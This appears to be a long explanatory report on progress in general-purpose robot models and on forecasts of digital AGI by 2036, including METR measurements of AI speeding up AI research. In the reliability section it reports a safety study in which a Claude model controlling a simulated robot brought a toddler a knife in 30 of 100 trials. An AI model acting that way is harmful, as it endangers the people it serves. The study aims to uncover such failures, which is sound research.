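Other developers divide the work in similar ways. Figure's Helix, announced in 2025 for the company's humanoids, pairs a slower model that interprets the scene with a small, fast one that controls the body. Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5 pairs a planning model with a VLA model that controls the robot's movements.

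There is often more than one good way to move. Suppose half of the people who demonstrated a task reached round the left side of a vase and half reached round the right. A model that learned the average of their movements would drive the robot's hand into the vase. Many VLA models avoid this with a technique called flow matching. During training, the software mixes a demonstrated movement *a* with random noise *ε*, in a proportion *t* between 0 and 1:

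noisy movement = tε + (1 − t)a

The model learns to predict ε − a, the direction from the real movement to the noise. To produce a new movement, it starts with pure noise and goes the opposite way in small steps. If the right movement for a joint is 10 degrees and the noise is −2, a perfect prediction is −12, and subtracting a fifth of −12 five times leads from −2 to 10. Different samples of noise may lead to the route on the left of the vase or the one on the right, but few should lead to the middle.

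### What the models learn from

Pretraining on the web gives a VLA model general knowledge. Google's robot data contained nothing about Taylor Swift, so RT-2 must have learned what she looks like from the internet and connected that to moving an arm. But a robot can know what a fridge is without knowing how hard to pull the door.

Developers mostly train general-purpose robots by imitation. People steer the robots through tasks by teleoperation while software records the images and commands, and the model learns to predict what the person did next. According to Lee, Google workers recorded more than 130,000 such episodes over 17 months, using 13 robots in three test kitchens.

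A model trained by plain imitation copies clumsy demonstrations along with good ones, and has few examples to learn from of how to recover from mistakes that a skilled operator wouldn't make. To reduce the copying of clumsy demonstrations, Ai and colleagues labelled each recording with its speed, its quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. The model could then learn from poor recordings without treating them as examples to follow. When the robot is in use, the prompt specifies quality 5 and no mistakes.

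A laundry experiment compared four models trained with the labels and four trained without them. In each group, one model learned from the best 30% of the recordings, one from the best 50%, one from the best 80% and one from all of them. The models trained with labels kept improving as the data grew, even though the average quality of the recordings fell. Without labels, adding poor recordings could make the robot perform worse.

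Reinforcement learning addresses the second weakness by having the robot learn from its own practice. In *π\*0.6* (2025), Physical Intelligence describes a method in which the robot attempts a task, a person sometimes steps in to correct it, and the developers retrain the model on all the attempts and corrections. A separate network estimates how promising each situation is, which lets the training distinguish actions that helped from actions that hurt. On some of the harder tasks, including making espresso and folding varied laundry, the method more than doubled successes per hour and cut failures by about half.

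### Results on real robots

π0.7 combines all of these kinds of training. Ai and colleagues report that a single model matched separate models specialised in making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry, and did the last two faster. They measured speed against their earlier robots, though, so the results don't show how long a person would take.

The company gave π0.7 a harder test in four kitchens and two bedrooms that weren't in its training data, using sequences of three to six instructions for tasks such as tidying items or cleaning up a spill. It followed the instructions much more often than the company's older models did. Across the experiments, success rates often exceeded 90% for tasks in the training data and fell to between 60% and 80% for new tasks or new pairings of task and robot.

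In one of those pairings, the company had trained small, light robots to fold shirts, then used π0.7 to control a pair of large industrial arms with which it hadn't been trained to do laundry. π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten of the company's most experienced operators, who had also never folded a shirt with those arms. The model was therefore about as good as a person controlling the same unfamiliar machine, which is a lower standard than a person folding a shirt by hand.

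It is hard to tell how much a "new" task differs from what a robot saw in training. Physical Intelligence's best-known example is a robot that puts a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which the company says it collected no demonstrations. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the training data included a video of another robot opening an air fryer and putting a bottle inside. The robot also needed step-by-step coaching. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports that human guidance raised its success rate from 5% to 95%.

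The coaching is still useful. Ai and colleagues turned the spoken instructions into training data for a second model, which then guided the robot about as well as the person had. For an employer, teaching a robot by talking to it would be much like showing a new colleague the job. But someone had to work out the steps first, and the company tried the method on only five tasks.

Commercial users currently adapt robot models to their tasks through laborious rounds of data collection and training. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) shows other companies using its models, including in a wheel loader that fills a dump truck in Utah with no operator inside. These companies collect demonstrations, train the model, test it, and use the failures to decide what data to collect next. One company spent four days on this process to get a robot to smooth the edges of a single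 kind of part. That is quick for industrial automation, but a general-purpose worker wouldn't need a new round of training for every part.

Nearly all of these results come from the developers' own tests. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) introduced a more independent way to compare models on real robots. Evaluators at seven academic institutions chose their own tasks and surroundings and compared the models two at a time. More than 600 trials produced a ranking of seven models that was more accurate than conventional testing would have given. But a ranking shows only how models perform relative to each other, so both models in a comparison might still be too unreliable for an employer to use.

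In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and a robotics company tested two models on 12 tabletop tasks, with 20 attempts at each. The researchers' own model succeeded 58% of the time, and Physical Intelligence's 2025 model π0.5 succeeded 27% of the time. The size of the lead is uncertain because researchers have less reason to get the best out of a rival's model than out of their own. Even the better model failed about two in five attempts, on tasks that didn't require the robot to leave the table.

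### Household chores in simulation

The most informative test of longer chores is the BEHAVIOR Challenge, which a Stanford team runs in a simulator. Every entrant controls the same wheeled robot with two arms and simple two-fingered grippers. The tasks range from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. In 2025 they took 6.6 minutes on average and up to about 14, according to *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), the winning team's report. The organisers rerun the leading entries on hidden versions of the tasks, so a team can't qualify by submitting only its best runs.

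A full success requires every part of the goal to be met at the end. The ranking uses the Q-score, which gives partial credit for the share of the goal the robot achieved. A robot that puts away three of four dishes scores 0.75 but doesn't count as a full success.

The record for full success rose from 12.4% in 2025 to 48.2% in 2026. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the runner-up, which reached 41.2% with a model that predicts future video as well as movements. Between the two years, the number of tasks in the contest doubled to 100, the number of homes rose from three to seven, and the time limit fell from 2 to 1.5 times the length of the average human demonstration.

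The 2025 winners offer a better comparison because they entered again with an improved version of the same model. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026), they report that the model's Q-score on the original 50 tasks rose from 0.26 to 0.37 despite the tighter limit. The model placed only ninth, so other teams had improved much more.

| System | Who ran the test | Full success |
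|---|---|---|
| 2025 winner, 50 tasks | Organisers, hidden versions | 12.4% |
| 2026 winner, 100 tasks | Organisers, hidden versions | 48.2% |
| He and colleagues, 100 tasks | Organisers, hidden versions | 41.2% |
| *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, 100 tasks | The developers, public versions | 45.4% |

Success rates vary widely between chores, which the averages don't show. The Robot Learning Collective, the team behind the 2025 winner, found that its robot had nearly mastered some tasks but failed all ten attempts at others. The Shanghai system in the last row of the table succeeded at least once on 88 of the 100 tasks. Much of the remaining problem is therefore making robots consistent at chores they can already sometimes complete.

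These scores make the robots look more capable than they are, for two reasons. The teams had 200 demonstrations of each task, but someone hiring a cleaner wouldn't supply 200 recordings of work in her own kitchen. The time limit is also based on how long people took when steering a robot. In the *TouchBridge* experiment, steering a robot took seven times as long as doing a task by hand. If that ratio applied here, a robot could take ten times as long as a person working by hand and still finish in time.

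General-purpose language models now compete with models built for robots. Larchenko and colleagues assigned 14 chores to an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which averaged a Q-score of 0.64, against 0.11 for their own model. They had picked chores on which the agent did better, so the gap would be smaller on a random selection. A paper by He and colleagues describes another Astra system, by SenseNova, that completed 37% of the 100 chores with one attempt at each. But preparation and execution took more than 400 minutes per chore, while the average human demonstration lasted about six minutes.

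A cheaper approach is to have a language model direct a VLA model. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) tested this on five of the BEHAVIOR chores. π0.5 alone completed 7 of 100 attempts, while a system in which a language model planned the work and responded to failures completed 37 of 100. Poor planning and recovery evidently cause many of the failures, though most attempts failed even with the language model's direction.

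### Moravec's paradox

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to make these abilities very good and largely unconscious. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, so people are not very good at it and find it hard.

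*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) tested language models on controlling a simulated humanoid in ten tasks, after five practice attempts at each. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. It succeeded every time at adding a number on an abacus and playing a melody on a toy piano. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together got only five dishes into the rack, and no model ended an episode with any laundry in the washing machine.

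The evolutionary explanation fits some of these results poorly. Walking is a far older skill than playing the piano, but every model walked the robot to its destination in every navigation episode. Laundry isn't beyond all robots either, since robots running π0.7 can fold it. The paradox describes which skills robots have been slow to acquire, but it doesn't prove that any are out of reach.

Robots may be worse at handling objects than at walking mainly because they have had too little suitable practice. Engineers can train robots to walk in simulation, where a robot can fall millions of times without damage and the main thing to model is a foot's contact with the ground. A wet shirt is much harder to simulate because it can crumple in countless ways.

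### The data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls robots' lack of experience a "100,000-year data gap", because a person would need roughly that long to read the text used to train a large language model. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If a model trains on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, someone reading 240 words a minute without stopping would take about 87,000 years to read them.

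Robot data sets are much smaller. The 20,000 BEHAVIOR demonstrations last 1,950 hours, or 81 days. The start-up Generalist AI said in late 2025 that it had collected 270,000 hours, or about 31 years, of people and robots handling real objects. The reading time is still nearly 3,000 times longer than that.

Years are a crude measure of experience, though, because sight supplies far more data per second than reading, as in LeCun's comparison with a four-year-old. A robot also doesn't have to learn everything from robot data, because a VLA model has already learned from web data what a dishwasher is for. Nobody knows how many years of experience a robot needs to become a competent cleaner, so we can't tell from the size of the gap how long it will take to close.

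Simulation can give robots more experience, but simulating a realistic home takes a lot of computation. The Shanghai researchers estimated that running 1,000 BEHAVIOR episodes one after another would take 1,275 hours. At the contest's time limits, those episodes contain at most about 146 hours of robot activity. With eight graphics processors and a lot of engineering, the team cut the time to 18 hours. Each processor therefore simulated roughly one hour of robot activity per hour, about as much practice as one real robot would get, but without the risk of breaking real objects. Simpler simulations run far faster, which is why they have worked so well for walking.

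Video of people is much more plentiful. π0.7 learned partly from first-person recordings, which included some of the kitchen appliances it later used under coaching. In *TouchBridge*, robots trained on recordings of people did almost as well as robots trained on teleoperation. Ordinary web video is less useful because it rarely shows exactly what the hands are doing and never shows how hard they press.

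The best reason to expect progress is that robots keep improving with more and better training. When Ai and colleagues removed the fifth of π0.7's robot data with the most varied tasks, the robot's success on tasks it hadn't seen fell substantially. Removing a random fifth had a much smaller effect. The variety of the data therefore matters more than the hours recorded, and a company that recorded robots folding another million shirts might gain little.

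Larchenko and colleagues show that robots can also learn more from the data they already have. Their model improved on the original 50 BEHAVIOR tasks with the same demonstrations of those tasks as in 2025. They had concluded that the earlier model was undertrained, so they focused mostly on training it for longer and more efficiently. They also made other changes, including adding the 50 new tasks, so longer training may not explain all of the improvement.

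Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough for paid work, then having them collect data as they work. Physical Intelligence hopes to get data from its customers in a similar way. If 100,000 robots worked round the clock, they would gather 100,000 years of experience in a year, but if they all sorted parcels, that experience would have little of the variety that helped π0.7.

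### The missing sense of touch

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, thinks that developers are collecting the wrong kind of data. In a 2025 essay, he argued that today's humanoids won't learn dexterity by watching people. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Human dexterity depends on touch. A hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and someone with numbed fingertips takes several times as long to pick up a match and light it.
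2. Machine learning succeeded with speech and images because engineers already knew how to record the signals that matter.
3. Nobody has a comparable way of recording touch, so the data sets consist mostly of video.
4. A robot trained on them therefore lacks the information that makes people dexterous.

The first premise is well supported for people, but a robot might manage with other information. π0.7 takes in only images and joint positions, with no sense of touch, and it can still peel vegetables and work an espresso machine. Its wrist cameras show whether cloth is slipping, and its joint positions show when the gripper has closed further than expected, which probably means it missed the object. Teleoperation systems also rarely let human operators feel what the robot touches, but people using a recent system could reliably install a light bulb.

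The Shanghai team's system checks whether an object moves with the robot's hand, because seeing the object between the gripper's fingers doesn't establish that the grasp is secure. In a coffee-making test that took about four minutes, the robot had to handle a paper filter, which is thin and easily bent. When it failed at one of two steps with the filter and simply tried again, it succeeded in 14 of 100 trials at one step and 8 of 100 at the other. Those numbers rose to 94 and 82 when the researchers added a component that took account of what had just happened, without adding a sense of touch.

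These results show that Brooks's conclusion is too strong for many household tasks, but they don't refute it for work that has to be done by feel, such as threading a nut onto a bolt behind a sink. Most of the successful robots also have two-fingered grippers, which avoid much of the difficulty of controlling a human-like hand. Brooks may well be right that robots will need touch data to do a plumber's or a nurse's work, and nobody knows how soon developers could collect enough of it.

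### Reliability and the cost of a mistake

A robot that rarely fails at any single step of a chore can still fail often at the whole chore, because each step is another chance to fail. Suppose that unloading a dishwasher takes 20 steps and that one failed step spoils the job. If each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, the robot finishes the chore 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). At 99.9% per step, it finishes 98% of the time.

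A 98% success rate per chore may still be too low for a household robot. If it did ten 20-step chores a day, it would fail at about 72 a year. To fail only once a year, it could make only one error in 73,000 steps, a success rate of about 99.9986% per step.

The ability to recover changes this arithmetic. Suppose again that each step succeeds 99% of the time, but that the robot notices its failures and gets one more try at the step. The table applies the recovery rates from the harder coffee-filter step to all 20 steps:

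| Share of failed steps that the robot recovers from | Success per step | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 82% |
| 8% | 99.08% | 83% |
| 82% | 99.82% | 96% |

Better recovery can therefore help almost as much as making the original movements ten times more reliable, but only when the robot can try again. It can pick up a dropped sock but can't repair a broken glass, and someone may step on the pieces before the robot notices them.

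A robot's physical mistakes are harder to undo than most mistakes in computer work. If an agent ruins a report, its user can restore yesterday's copy in a few seconds. Some digital mistakes are permanent, such as a payment to the wrong person, but software can hold the payment until someone approves it. A home has no earlier version to restore, and asking a person to approve every movement would defeat the purpose of having a robot. Small errors can also cause trouble later. The Shanghai researchers point out that a robot may recover from a bad grasp but end up holding the object at an angle that makes it impossible to put down properly.

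The worst failures involve people. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) gave five of Anthropic's Claude models control of a simulated robot in six everyday situations. The models behaved well in nearly every case when they only answered questions about these situations in text, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled the robot. One model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the tests to provoke failures, so these aren't the rates to expect in a real home. But a success rate for household chores would hide how serious such a failure is, because it would count bringing a toddler a knife the same as folding a shirt badly.

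## Forecasts of digital AGI by 2036

Forecasts that researchers made or updated in 2026 put something like digital AGI anywhere from 2027 to the second half of the century. Some of this spread comes from differing definitions, but most of it would remain under a single definition, because forecasters disagree about how far progress on tests carries over to jobs and how much AI will speed up its own development.

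### What each forecast counts

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in April and May 2026 about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This is a stricter standard than digital AGI, which has to match a competent professional. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, uses "AGI" to mean a system with all the cognitive abilities people have. His colleague Shane Legg's "minimal AGI" only has to do the cognitive tasks people can typically do.

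The AI Futures Project, the group behind a 2025 scenario called *AI 2027*, forecasts three milestones. It defines two of them by what an AI company would choose to do:

- **Automated Coder:** the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.
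- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks 15 people's and groups' forecasts of when AI will do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. FutureSearch admits that some of the forecasters' definitions fit this description only loosely.

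| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What it counts | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047, on the same condition |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI", which passes four set tests | Median August 2028 |
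| Legg | December 2025 | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 |
| Hassabis | January 2026 | All human cognitive abilities | 50% by 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028, on the same condition |

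The Metaculus date is weak evidence of when digital AGI will arrive, because a system could pass all four tests and still be unable to hold a job. The Automated Coder covers only one occupation. Top-Expert-Dominating AI would be more capable than digital AGI requires, so if it were available at a reasonable price, digital AGI would have arrived too.

The institute's experts and the AI Futures Project both forecast AI that surpasses good professionals across desk work, but they disagree about when it will arrive. The experts' answers imply less than a 20% chance by the end of 2036, while the AI Futures forecasters give 35–65% by the end of 2027. The experts answered before several striking results came out. The AI Futures forecasters are a handful of people who work from a shared model, so their agreement with one another is weak evidence.

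In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at less than 50%, "but not so far under 50%". If nobody slows development, he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

### How the forecasts have moved

In a 2023 LessWrong debate about when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 (4 years away), Ajeya Cotra's was 2036 (13 years) and Ege Erdil's was 2063 (40 years).

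After moving his forecast later than 2027, Kokotajlo has moved it earlier again. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he made a judgement call to cut the length of task he thought an Automated Coder would need to complete 80% of the time from three years to one. With task lengths doubling every four months, as he assumed, that change alone brings the forecast forward by about six months. By August the team was looking for other methods. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which task length would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would.

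METR then published its study of AI research at Anthropic in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call it the biggest single reason for their new forecasts. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had estimated a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029.

Cotra, who now works at METR but had no part in the study, considers it the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, though she presents this as where the trend points, not as her own median. Erdil's reasoning has changed the least, but his forecast has moved substantially. In 2025 he put the full automation of remote work at around 2045, which is 18 years earlier than his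 2023 answer but still after 2036.

The wider group of forecasters that FutureSearch tracks has changed direction repeatedly. Most moved their dates earlier from 2023 to early 2025, but several moved them later during 2025, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the Metaculus community. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier. FutureSearch points out that a good forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of her next update, because if she expects to move earlier next month, she has reason to move now. Zvi criticizes the November rush on the same grounds, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months.

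### The case for arrival by 2036

The argument for digital AGI within the decade rests on four premises:

1. The trends in what AI can do will continue.
2. Gains on benchmarks will carry over to jobs.
3. Developers can fix the deficits that remain, such as poor judgement.
4. AI will speed up AI research, which brings the rest forward.

The four premises aren't independent, because faster research would make it easier to fix the deficits and keep the trends going. If each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four hold would therefore be higher than the 41% (0.8⁴) that independence would give. The fourth premise also isn't strictly necessary, because ten years is a long time even at the ordinary pace of research.

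### Will the trends continue?

Most people who extrapolate AI progress start from METR's time horizons. METR gives a model tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates how long each takes a skilled person. The model succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to this decline, and the time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

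On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements that included much longer tasks. In the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

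A working year of 46 weeks is about five and a half doublings longer than a working week. Counting from Astra's release in September 2026, the trend would reach year-long tasks in about May 2028. It would reach them in early 2032 if the doubling time lengthened to a year, and in late 2035 if it lengthened to 20 months. The trend would therefore still be well short of year-long tasks in 2036 only if it slowed enormously or stopped.

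The measurements are uncertain. Lee points out that METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks available. METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the January 2026 version of its suite, and it estimated the rest. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that METR drew its human testers from a small and biased sample of its peers. These are good reasons to distrust any single figure, but they matter less for a date in the 2030s. Overestimating the horizon by a factor of four shifts the trend by only two doublings, or about seven months at the current pace.

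Limits on computing power are a more serious worry. The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Much recent progress came from reinforcement learning, or training through practice, which companies could expand quickly because it began as a small part of their computing budgets. A tenfold increase adds 9% to the total bill when reinforcement learning takes 1% of the budget, but multiplies the bill by 5.5 when it takes half. Looking further ahead, Erdil argues that the past decade's huge growth in computing produced only a handful of major new abilities, and that companies can manage few more increases of that size before they run short of money, chips and electricity.

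Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR looked for such limits at Anthropic and saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months. METR's view changed several times during the study, and it has little confidence in this conclusion, which also covers only a small part of the period to 2036. Ord's argument makes a slowdown before 2030 seem quite likely, but he doesn't show that progress would slow more than fivefold, as it would have to for AI to remain unable to do year-long tasks until after 2036.

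The accuracy of an earlier aggressive forecast, AI 2027, suggests how much to discount similar ones. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. A critic who expected the trends to break in 2025 would have been less accurate.

### Extrapolating the Remote Labor Index

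The Remote Labor Index is closer to paid work than METR's tasks are. The best agent's score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to a reported 41.3% on 10 November 2026, about 12.4 months later. A straight line through those two points would pass 100% in about 19 months, which is impossible on any later date, so forecasters usually extrapolate percentages in log-odds:

log-odds = ln[p/(1 − p)]

Here p is the share of projects completed, and p/(1 − p) is the odds, the ratio of successes to failures. The odds can grow without limit while p stays below 100%. The calculation goes as follows:

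1. At 2.5%, the log-odds are ln(0.025/0.975) = −3.66. At 41.3%, they are −0.35.
2. The increase is 3.31 in 12.4 months, or 0.267 a month. Each month multiplies the odds of success by about 1.3.
3. The log-odds of 90% are 2.20, which is 2.55 above the current score. At 0.267 a month, that takes 9.5 months.
4. The log-odds of 99% are 4.60, which takes 18.5 months.

The leading score comes from one model, Claude Fable 5.2, which scored almost twice as high as the runner-up. Starting from the runner-up's 21.3% instead gives a slower monthly rise and a longer way to go:

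| Score taken as the current level | Monthly rise in log-odds | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41.3% (best model) | 0.267 | 9.5 months, August 2027 | 18.5 months, May 2028 |
| 21.3% (second-best model) | 0.190 | 18 months, May 2028 | 31 months, June 2029 |

The dates in both rows are for reaching a score on this index. They are not forecasts of digital AGI, because a system could score 99% and still be unable to keep a remote job.

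They aren't reliable forecasts of the score, either. The rise reflects bigger budgets and better equipment as well as better models, and those improvements can't all happen again. The remaining projects may also be the hardest kind, in which case the log-odds could stop rising steadily even if AI kept improving at everything else. Human freelancers would probably score below 100% too, so the score in the last column may be unattainable.

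Still, given this calculation, anyone who expects the index to take decades to fill has to explain why its rise would become at least several times slower, starting soon.

### Do benchmark gains carry over to jobs?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), Gary Marcus argued that METR's graph didn't justify the panic over it. He objected that a 50% success rate is a low bar, since generative AI's central problem is reliability. He also argued that because nearly all the tasks involve software, a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do most things a person can do in 16 hours. His example was watching a new two-hour film and discussing its plot sensibly.

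Since then, companies have begun to publish results from their own work, which support Marcus on reliability. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from company data that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives tasks 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. The 16-minute figure already includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools.

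OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

These numbers and Naam's are compatible, as a rough version of METR's method shows. Treat the two groups as tasks of three and six hours, and draw a straight line through their log-odds as task length doubles. The last two rows of the table come from that line:

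| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied length at 50% success | 54 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| Implied length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

By this estimate, the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete half the time grew 2.6-fold in seven months, but the shorter length they complete reliably grew by only about a third.

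The forecast depends heavily on which of these rates continues. The reliable length has to double nearly 13 times to go from 16 minutes to a working year. That takes a little over five years at the faster rate of one doubling every five months. At the slower rate, about 19 months per doubling, it takes about 20 years, and digital AGI by 2036 looks unlikely. To reach a working year by the end of 2036, the reliable length would have to double every nine or ten months. The slower rate is less certain because it comes from projecting two points onto much shorter tasks, and small errors in the percentages would change it a lot. But Naam also finds that the 80% figure at OpenAI has grown far more slowly than the benchmark trend.

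New evidence also supports the other half of Marcus's complaint, that the tasks are too narrow. METR's November update included work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations designed by models and considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures fit Hong's finding that no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

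Defenders of the premise can reply that benchmark gains do carry over to real work, but with a delay. Naam concedes that a hundredfold gap between the two is only about seven doublings. If each doubling takes four months, real-world performance would trail the benchmarks by a little over two years. This reply works if the gap stays the same size, but Naam argues that it is growing. If he is right, the delay will keep getting longer and dates forecast from benchmarks will become less useful.

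### Can developers fix what is missing?

Reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answer, which helps explain why models improved so quickly at mathematics and code. It is harder to use where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. For example, it may take a year to find out whether a researcher chose a good new direction, so a model can't be trained on a million such choices.

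Older technologies also suggest that the later stages of progress can be slow. *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab* notes that chess programs took about 30 years to go from passable amateur play to beating the world champion, and that self-driving cars took years to go from handling 99% of driving to handling all of it. If AI models' judgement at work improves as slowly, digital AGI could miss 2036 even though models are already useful at nearly every desk job.

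Chess may be a misleading comparison, because for most of those 30 years few people worked on it and computers were very slow. The rise in Remote Labor Index scores is a better reply, because it suggests that AI's known weaknesses have been shrinking. There could also have been progress despite METR's result of no useful evaluations, since the models' designs might be getting steadily better without yet being good enough to use.

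Lifland and colleagues treat research taste, their term for judgement in research, as a quantity that rises along with other abilities. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line, they get a Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027. This assumes that research taste will keep improving at roughly the same rate as checkable skills, and results on METR's judgement tasks give reason to doubt this. Sayash Kapoor, who has long argued that AGI isn't a milestone, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and that a fuller understanding needs much more work.

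Nobody has shown that judgement is beyond current methods. Developers can pay experts to grade work that software can't, but this is slower and more expensive than automatic checking, so this premise fits arrival in the early or middle 2030s better than arrival in 2027.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to data on training, computing and unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in computing wasn't the cause, and they guessed that AI caused around 80% of the current acceleration.

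A doubling implies that AI is helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra explains why:

1. Overall progress comes from better software and from more computing. Suppose that each contributes half. If computing grows at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total, because (3 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 2.
2. Software progress needs researchers' work and also computing for their experiments. In a simple model where both matter equally, progress goes with the square root of the work, so tripling it takes nine times as much work. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the range at four to nine times.
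3. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so staying at the faster pace takes more help every month.

She estimates a speed-up of roughly ten times, with wide uncertainty. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave a similar estimate of 12 times, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence.

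Answers from OpenAI's staff suggest a much smaller speed-up. The median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. If a team's output is proportional to its size, this implies that agents make the team only about 1.7 times as productive (1/0.6). A team made ten times as productive should be willing to lose 90% of its people. People may be reluctant to trade away colleagues, even hypothetically, and the speed-up at OpenAI may differ from that at Anthropic. But the gap between 1.7 and 10 is large enough to cast doubt on the higher figure.

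Outsiders can't properly check METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even the acceleration is hard to see from outside. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that a chart of public models alone can be read as showing a single jump with no lasting change of pace, and that ruling this out requires including the unreleased models.

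The doubling may have other explanations. METR acknowledges that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis does not determine how much AI contributed.

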